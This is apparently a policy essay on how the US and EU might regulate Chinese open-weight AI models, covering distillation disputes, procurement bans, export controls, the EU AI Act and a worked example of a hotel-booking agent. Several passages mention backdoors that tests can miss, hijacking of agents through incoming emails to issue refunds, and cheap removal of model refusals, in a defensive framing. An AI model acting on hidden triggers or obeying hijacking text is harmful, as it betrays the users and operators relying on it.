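Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days officials were again discussing restrictions. Axios reported signs that the administration could ban the most advanced Chinese models, though its sources disagreed about how. One expected a mix of procurement rules, threats of Entity listing and public pressure on American users, which the source called "slower and more durable" than a ban. Another described a plan to publicise the models' security weaknesses and encourage American alternatives.

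Price partly explained the urgency. Notebookcheck lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5. If the clinic's 30,000 notes a month had 1,000 tokens each, reading them would cost $4.20 with DeepSeek's model and $150 with OpenAI's. Chinese models were also receiving 46.4% of requests on the marketplace OpenRouter, against 35.7% for American models, though one marketplace is a poor guide to the whole economy.

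People who favoured restrictions pointed to possible backdoors, growing dependence on China and the models' improving ability to hack. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, thought commercial interests were behind the campaign. He wrote on X that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that those labs or their allies approached the administration with an idea for a ban every three to five months. Closed labs would gain from a ban, but the security concerns could still be valid, and not all the labs were publicly calling for restrictions. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to judge the accusations against Moonshot and called distillation a technical issue. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, wanted Americans to embrace those models.

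The administration narrowed its public complaint within four days. On 20 July, the discussion was about restricting Chinese open models. By 24 July, Notebookcheck reports, Michael Kratsios was defending open models and calling legitimate distillation a vital part of open development. He now objected to covert, industrial-scale distillation, which he had accused Moonshot of two days earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and being added to the Entity List were possible in such cases.

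House Republicans had already tried this approach in April with a bill drafted by Representative Bill Huizenga. Under the bill, the government would identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copied American models and consider listing or sanctioning them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

A rule against covert distillation would punish a developer for what it did rather than where it is based, so a Chinese company that trained its models without fake accounts would not be punished. The rule would also threaten American users of open models less than a ban on all such models would. But the government would have to prove its accusation, and Kratsios published no logs showing that Fable's answers had gone into K3. Even if the government proved its case, K3's weights, which Moonshot published on 27 July,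 would remain in circulation.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told CNBC that procurement bans were a realistic option but that it was "ultimately impossible" to ban China's open-source models, according to Slashdot.

### What the government has adopted since

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by the middle of October the US government had put no Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. A Reuters article of 18 November, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, reported that officials had still "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action" against Chinese AI companies. A week later the Commerce Department added seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list, and said it was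 concerned that they might divert advanced chips.

Officials had instead discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb said the few Chinese models it uses run only through approved American providers. Guests who read only "we use Qwen" on its website would not learn this, and many would probably assume that Alibaba could read their messages.

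Congress has been more active, though it has not enacted anything since the 2025 defence act. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). On 1 October Josh Gottheimer, the lead sponsor of the 2025 bill on DeepSeek's app, introduced the China FIREWALL Act with Nick LaLota. Zhou reports that it would bar federal agencies from using models developed by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. In 20 months, the scope of Gottheimer's bills had widened from one company's app to every model from a group of countries, including those inside American products. The new bill would probably prevent Cursor from selling Composer 2 to federal agencies.

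Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would require the Pentagon to ban models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba. This suggests that the secretary had not already used the optional guidance to ban them. The ban would also cover any model whose weights or training outputs are "substantially derived" from a restricted one through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantization, the rounding that makes a model's files smaller.

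That provision would clearly ban R1 1776. It could also count an American model trained partly on Kimi's answers as a derivative, even though the model shares none of Kimi's weights. Zhou gives no threshold for "substantially", and there are several ways to set one. Cursor says that a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, but every weight in the finished model started as one of Kimi's. As of October the provision was only a proposal.

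### Is a developer's country a good basis for a rule?

A rule based on origin is attractive because a buyer can apply it without testing anything. A procurement officer usually knows who made a model but almost never knows whether it has a backdoor, since tests can miss a hidden trigger. A government that waited for proof of a backdoor might get it only after an attack. On this view, a country's record and its power over its companies are reasonable grounds for refusing their models in sensitive work, just as an employer can refuse a security clearance without proving that the applicant is a spy.

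Waiting can also be expensive. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that the House intelligence committee had warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, years before Congress paid to remove their equipment. It also cites the Chinese drone maker DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies were already using its drones widely when the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. Renamed AI models inside other products may be even harder to find, and an early rule would spare later buyers from having to look for them.

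One objection to rules based on a model's country of origin is that they ignore other differences in risk. In CAISI's tests, outsiders could easily hijack agents based on DeepSeek's models, but the known attacks failed on GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese. An agency that obeyed the rule by replacing GLM-5.2 with a weaker American open model could make its agents less secure. Strangers can also plant a backdoor in an American model by getting documents into its training data. An origin rule treats a copy of R1 on an isolated server the same as DeepSeek's own app, though only the app sends prompts to China.

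A model's origin is also harder to identify than a phone's or a drone's, because models are often built from other models. It is unclear how several of the American texts apply to R1 1776. DeepSeek's Llama-based models and Cursor's Kimi-based model each combine American and Chinese work. Lawmakers can write a stricter definition, as the Senate has tried to do, but contractors then have to trace training data as well as weights. Covering more derivatives therefore weakens the argument that a rule based on origin saves buyers trouble.

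Removing models later would also be harder for some companies than for others. DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models quickly, while Anysphere would have more trouble because it has spent heavily on retraining Kimi. A ban could also leave American security teams without a model that will simulate attacks when closed models refuse.

These considerations favour origin rules most where a foreign state has a strong reason to plant something in a model and the buyer has good substitutes. Both are true of the Pentagon, so section 1532 is defensible even though nobody has found a backdoor in R1. It would be more defensible if it did not single out one developer, since a contractor can comply by replacing R1 with Kimi K3, whose developer is under the same government. The argument for an origin rule is much weaker for a company like Airbnb, which would have to give up a cheap model that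 sends Alibaba no data.

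## Which kind of rule fits which risk?

A rule about who may read the messages of Airbnb's guests would protect their privacy whichever model answered. A ban on Alibaba's Qwen would do little to protect it, because Alibaba never receives the messages. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on AI regulation, proposes that each rule target whoever controls a particular decision. A host decides how long to keep prompts, a developer decides what to train into the weights before release, and whoever runs a copy decides what that copy can open or send.

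Officials often write rules about a name instead. The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) describes an October order from the Department of Homeland Security that bans "DeepSeek technology" from the systems of all federal civilian agencies. That phrase alone does not make clear whether the order covers R1 on Bedrock.

### Rules for whoever runs the service

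The United States already has a rule that fits the risk of data reaching China. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has restricted deals that give Chinese companies access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. For health data, the limit is 10,000 people in 12 months, and it applies even if names are removed. An American who buys a service from a Chinese supplier above that limit has to meet federal security requirements. These are meant to keep the supplier from reading the data, but a hosted model has to read a note to summarise it. The clinic with 1,000 notes a day would therefore have to give up DeepSeek's API on the eleventh day if each note concerned a different patient.

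The clinic could run R1 on Bedrock, since no Chinese company would receive the notes. It would gain nothing by switching from DeepSeek's API to Moonshot's. In both cases, this rule works better than a ban on DeepSeek by name. But it does not cover a country doctor with 3,000 patients, who falls below the limit, or the office manager's supplier contract, which is not sensitive personal data.

Her employer has to protect the contract through its own procurement terms. Useful terms would name the company that runs the model, forbid it to forward prompts, limit how long it keeps them (including in caches) and require notice before any of this changes. Amazon's customers needed such notice in June 2026. A term that only specifies where the data is stored is weaker, because American legal orders also apply to data on AWS's servers in Frankfurt. A buyer who worries about foreign governments also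 has to check who owns the operator.

Hosts can also act against misuse, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often the best positioned to do so. A legal duty could require a host to identify its customers, filter dangerous requests, look for attacks spread over many requests and cut off attackers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, which would have been a start. The attacker in South Korea probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, so the duty would have to cover resellers too. A host could require each reseller to assign a separate code to each customer, so that the host could block one attacker without cutting off the reseller's other customers.

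A duty to filter needs careful wording because attacks are rare. Suppose a host receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them come from attackers. A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand would flag 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. A law that made the host close every flagged account would mostly punish innocent customers. A more sensible law would require the host to look more closely at accounts that the filter flags repeatedly.

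That closer look requires logs, which thieves and governments want. A duty to keep prompts should therefore set both a minimum and a maximum retention period. Duties on hosts also don't affect people who run the weights themselves, or hosts in countries without such duties. But they do make attacks slower and more expensive, which makes them more useful than a ban that attackers can ignore.

### Rules for the weights

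"Evaluation" can mean a developer testing a model before publishing it, to find out what strangers could do with it, or a buyer testing it before use, to find out whether it is safe to rely on. The developer's test matters more for misuse because nobody can undo a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report comparing several countries' approaches, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers, in which a rigorous risk assessment determines how open a release should be. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a similar position, calling a ban on open models a terrible idea but opposing any exemption from duties to reduce risk.

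The American government could require such a test for OpenAI's next open-weight model, but it cannot make Zhipu, in Beijing, take one. Even in the United States, the requirement might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way.

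Buyers can test any model they can download, but testing well takes a lot of work. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one CrowdStrike found in R1's code for Tibet, a charity would need about 400 answers with its name in the prompt and 400 without. Someone would then have to check all 800 for flaws. Few charities could do this for every new version. It makes more sense for a public body such as CAISI to test each version once and publish the results, and for buyers to test only what is specific to their own use.

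Signing a model's files reveals tampering. The developer uses a secret key to sign a list of the files' fingerprints. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the list and whether the files have changed since. If the Chinese government ordered DeepSeek to delete its official pages, people could still verify a signed copy they got from a stranger. But a signature is no evidence that the model behaves well, since a developer who built in a backdoor would sign those files too.

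Any retraining changes the files, so the original signature no longer matches. The maker of a derivative has to sign the new version and record what it came from. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, already have fields for AI models. A good entry for Composer 2 would give Kimi K2.5 as the base, Cursor as the company that retrained it, and the version and date. It should also name the host, since a buyer who learns only that a product contains Kimi does not know who receives the prompts.

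Limits on an agent's permissions are the easiest of these rules to check, because an auditor can read the list of tools. Meta's rule of thumb for its own agents, published in October 2025, is that without a person's approval an agent should be able to do at most two of these three things in one session: read text from strangers, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or send messages outside. An email assistant that reads incoming mail, opens client files and sends replies without approval breaks this rule whether it runs on R1, GLM-5.2 or Claude. The rule would also give some protection against a hidden backdoor, which testing cannot rule out.

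### Rules for the developer

Sanctions work by blocking payments. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, American cloud companies could no longer pay it for the right to host Kimi K3, and many would drop the model. Sanctions on DeepSeek would end American payments for its API, but DeepSeek would lose no revenue from R1's weights, which it already gives away. Sanctions therefore affect a developer's service and its newer, more restrictive licences much more than its older weights.

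Ownership reviews fit a narrower set of cases. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review a Chinese company's purchase of an American one. If a Chinese developer tried to buy an American host, the committee would have good reason to object, because the buyer could get the host's logs. The committee has nothing to review when an American firm downloads R1, because no company is being bought. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has also barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of the largest models. That may slow the development of future models but does not affect existing ones.

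Export controls are the most debated instrument. In a September article on open-weight models, Khawam argues that they "can still work—but only at the right chokepoints" once weights are public and the developer has lost control. A chokepoint is a place where a government can still withhold something people need. This argument usefully corrects the idea that publication ends all control. It can be tested on a large model such as Kimi K3.

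Moonshot needs advanced chips to train its models, so controls on chips can delay or weaken its next one. Before publication, a government with power over the developer can stop the release, but for Kimi that government is China's. After publication, anyone can copy the files, so rules can restrict only the hardware and the help people need to run them. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need 12 of them just to hold K3's files.

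At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, a criminal could rent those 12 for less than $900 a day, so controls on hardware would not stop a one-off attack unless the cloud company noticed who was renting. They could matter for a foreign army or a company that wants to serve millions of users, because use on that scale takes thousands of chips for years. They would do little about smaller models, since a compressed V3 ran on a single desktop computer. Controls on chips could therefore limit large-scale use, but they are a poor way to prevent the removal of safeguards.

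The hosted service is the last chokepoint, and the US government used it against Anthropic in June. Lawfare calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it. There is a case for controlling access as well as weights. Just Security points out that a foreign adversary might get controlled technical information, such as code for missile guidance, by asking a hosted model. But the legal basis is uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, describes the export regulations as a plausible basis but notes a dispute over whether using an API from abroad is an "export".

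The control also pushed customers towards weights that Washington could not restrict. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model any company could run on its own hardware. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, concludes that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Even if that is true, they can still delay a particular buyer, so a government needs to decide whether it is trying to delay buyers or determine who leads.

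### The diffusion rule's exception for published weights

The Biden administration had planned a different kind of control. On 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, it announced a rule on the worldwide spread of advanced chips and models (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The rule would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies based in allied countries. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the rule, that threshold was about double the number used to train the most advanced models of the time.

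The rule exempted any model whose weights the developer had published. A company could therefore need a licence to copy a closed model to a data centre in Brazil, but not to publish its weights for anyone in Brazil to download. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that this makes the rule largely symbolic.

That criticism is too harsh, because the rule was meant to keep valuable closed weights from being stolen or diverted, and a licence is useless for a file that is already public. The exemption made sense for weights that were already published, but it handled the decision to publish poorly, since a developer could escape the control by publishing its weights and giving up the secrecy that the rule was meant to protect.

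R1 would have been far below the rule's threshold in any case. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, so nobody knows how the exemption would have worked in practice.

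### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, distinguishes between the company that makes a general-purpose model, the company that builds a product on it and the organisation that uses the product. The Act applies to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

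| Role | Example | Main duties | What the Act exempts for open releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | DeepSeek, for R1 | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | The documents for regulators and builders, unless the model poses "systemic risk" |
| System provider | A firm that sells a recruitment tool built on R1 | For high-risk uses, manage risks, test the system and allow for human oversight; for chatbots, tell people they are talking to a machine | Most duties for free, open-source systems, but not those for high-risk uses or the duty to inform people |
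| Deployer | An employer that uses the tool | For high-risk uses, follow the instructions, supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months | Nothing specific |

DeepSeek would still have to publish a summary of R1's training data, the part of the model it has not released. It has until August 2027 to do so because R1 came out before the duties for models began in August 2025. A model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the estimate above, training V3 took about a third of that.

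The exemption also depends on the licence. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, models don't qualify if their licences forbid commercial use or require some users to make a separate commercial agreement. R1's MIT licence meets this condition, but MiniMax's non-commercial licence for M2.7 does not. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't either, because large hosting businesses need Moonshot's agreement.

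Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. By Cursor's account, its training of Composer 2 took about three times as much computing as the Kimi base. That is nine times the Commission's threshold, so Cursor would be a model provider in Europe. Perplexity would not become the provider of R1 1776. Even if each of its 40,000 prompts had come with 10,000 tokens of text, the total would be 400 million tokens, compared with V3's 14.8 trillion.

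This test makes sense for paperwork, because whoever did most of the training knows most about the model, but it is a bad guide to danger. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals costs a few thousand dollars, far below a third of what Zhipu must have spent, so someone who did this and published the result would not count as the new model's provider. A better test for safety duties would be whether the modifier had changed how the model responds to harmful requests.

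The Act treats products differently, making a company the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. An employer that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants would take on the provider's duties, even without retraining it. This is closer to the principle that responsibility should rest with whoever has control, since the employer chose the dangerous use.

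The EU amended the AI Act this summer through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments, in force since 27 July, did not delay the duties on general-purpose models or most of the transparency duties, which apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that they expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models.

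Third-party hosts fit awkwardly into this scheme. AWS did not make R1, and the customer decides what to use it for, so the Act seems to give AWS few duties when it only rents out the model. Data protection law covers what AWS does with personal data, but a duty to watch for misuse would need a separate rule.

### What the House committees recommended

The November report by the two House committees makes 12 recommendations, under headings ranging from "Build the American Alternative" to "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies". The table lists the main ones, based on accounts by Bot Mutiny, Smalley and IANS.

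| Recommendation | What it addresses | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| An American open-weight initiative | Dependence on Chinese developers' future weights | Removal of safeguards, which is as easy with American weights |
| A standard for recording a model's origin | Weights and derivatives | How the model behaves |
| An AI bill of materials | Models hidden inside products | Where prompts go, unless the list names the host |
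| A bar on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers | Weights and services, by the developer's country | Hijacking of American models |
| A bar on Chinese models in high-risk infrastructure functions | Weights and services, by country and use | The same |
| Systematic evaluation of Chinese models | Weights | Faults in models from elsewhere |
| Scrutiny of American firms that sell training data to Chinese laboratories | Developers | Models already published |

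The bill of materials and the evaluations best fit the problems the committees found. They also work well together, because a buyer who learned that Composer 2 contained Kimi could then look up how Kimi behaves. Both would be more useful if they covered every model, since a buyer comparing two models needs results for each.

The bar on high-risk infrastructure functions is better designed than a ban on all use by power companies, because it depends on what the model does. A utility could presumably keep using Qwen to summarise meetings but could not let it operate switches. The federal bar is blunter. It would remove even a copy of GLM-5.2 on a laboratory's isolated server unless the laboratory got a waiver, so much depends on how narrow the waivers turn out to be.

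None of the measures in the table would stop an ordinary business from sending its customers' data to DeepSeek's API. The Justice Department's rule on bulk data covers some of those transfers.

### Could a government ban open weights altogether?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) raise three difficulties with a general ban: what it would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (a country's ability to control the technology it relies on).

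The American bills on Chinese models have already shown that such rules are hard to draft, and enforcing them would be harder still. A compressed V3 fits on a portable drive, and if a company runs it behind its own firewall, inspectors cannot observe anything from outside. An earlier Just Security article expected even partial limits on access to open models to be porous, and favored choosing a form of release for each model according to its risks.

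Concern for sovereignty gives other countries a reason not to join an American ban on open weights. A government that banned them would leave its companies with hosted models that Washington or Beijing can switch off. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Singapore's national AI programme chose to build its main language model on Qwen, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen two days after Washington cut off Fable. If other countries ignored an American ban, it would mainly affect law-abiding Americans.

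These difficulties weigh against a general ban on weights that are already public. They are a weaker objection to stopping one exceptionally dangerous release, because a government then has to deal with only one developer and no copies exist yet. *Responsibility follows control* would allow a government to stop a release only if safeguards in products and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

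### When one product combines all three

A serious objection to writing separate rules for the developer, the weights and the service is that most people buy a product that already combines them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's approach as giving the weights away, selling the "stack" around them (cloud servers, support and other software) and owning the resulting dependency. Meinhardt and colleagues note that some Chinese local governments reportedly run DeepSeek's models on their own premises while keeping up a "feedback loop" with DeepSeek's model team. A rule that treated those installations as mere downloaded files would miss the developer's continuing involvement.

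Separate rules can handle bundled products if they are based on a product's connections rather than its label. A self-hosted model that sends error reports to its developer, or installs the developer's updates automatically, is partly a service and should meet the rules for services. If Huawei's cloud runs DeepSeek's model for a South African bank, the bank needs to apply the rules on hosts to Huawei and the rules on weights to the model. More than one rule applies to a bundle, but this does not make a single rule about "Chinese AI" more accurate.

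The House committees also worry about losing track of which model a product was built on, and this problem is harder to solve. A dishonest seller can leave the base model off a bill of materials, and a buyer who reaches the product only through an API cannot inspect the weights. Comparing weights can often reveal that one model came from another, but it provides little evidence about a model that somebody trained only on another model's answers.

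However, a buyer can manage several of the risks without knowing a model's origin. Who sees the prompts depends on who runs the model, and a hijacked agent can reach only what its tools allow. Origin matters mostly for backdoors, political bias, licences and future updates. A buyer can make the seller contractually liable for a false record, and refuse to use a model of unknown origin where sabotage would be disastrous. A defence ministry may reasonably decide that these precautions still leave too much risk and exclude all models from a particular country.

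### A booking company with a retrained Qwen

Suppose a hotel-booking company in Chicago has retrained a downloaded Qwen model on 100 million tokens of its old support conversations. It rents servers from an American cloud company and runs the model as an agent that reads 2,000 guest emails a day, looks up bookings and issues refunds. Some of the guests live in Europe.

The booking company should start with its cloud contract, because the cloud company is the only outsider that could hold the guests' messages. The contract should forbid the cloud company from keeping or sharing prompts. Alibaba receives no messages, so the Justice Department's rule does not prevent this arrangement. The booking company should also keep few logs, because European data protection law applies to its European guests and American authorities can demand any logs that exist.

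Next, the company should check the signature or fingerprints of the original Qwen weight files, record the base model and its own changes, and test the exact file it will run, in each language its guests use.

The agent poses the most immediate danger, since it reads strangers' emails, sees private bookings and moves money. The surrounding software should check the identity of the guest who wrote and let the agent open only that guest's booking. Even if the company caps each refund at $200, an attacker who hijacked the agent through every email could take $400,000 in a day, so the company also needs a daily limit. A limit of $5,000, after which a person has to approve each refund, would reduce the worst day's loss to a small fraction of that.

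Under the EU's AI Act, the company is the provider and deployer of a system, and must make sure European guests know they are writing to a machine. It is not a model provider. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so if the company started from one of those, its own training added roughly one token for every 360,000 in Alibaba's. If it later used the model to choose between job applicants, the system would be high-risk, and the company would have to meet the duties for such systems from December 2027.

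Rules aimed at Alibaba would affect the company using its model mainly when that company wants to move to the next version. Adding Alibaba to the Entity List would not affect the copy the company already has, though a broader sanction might raise legal questions about that copy and could cut off paid support. The company can prepare by keeping its training conversations and tests, so that it can retrain and check a different base model.

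If the company had a federal contract and Congress adopted the committees' recommendation, the company could not use its Qwen agent to book rooms for government employees without a waiver, however well it protected their data. Without one, it would have to use a different model for that contract or replace Qwen for everyone.
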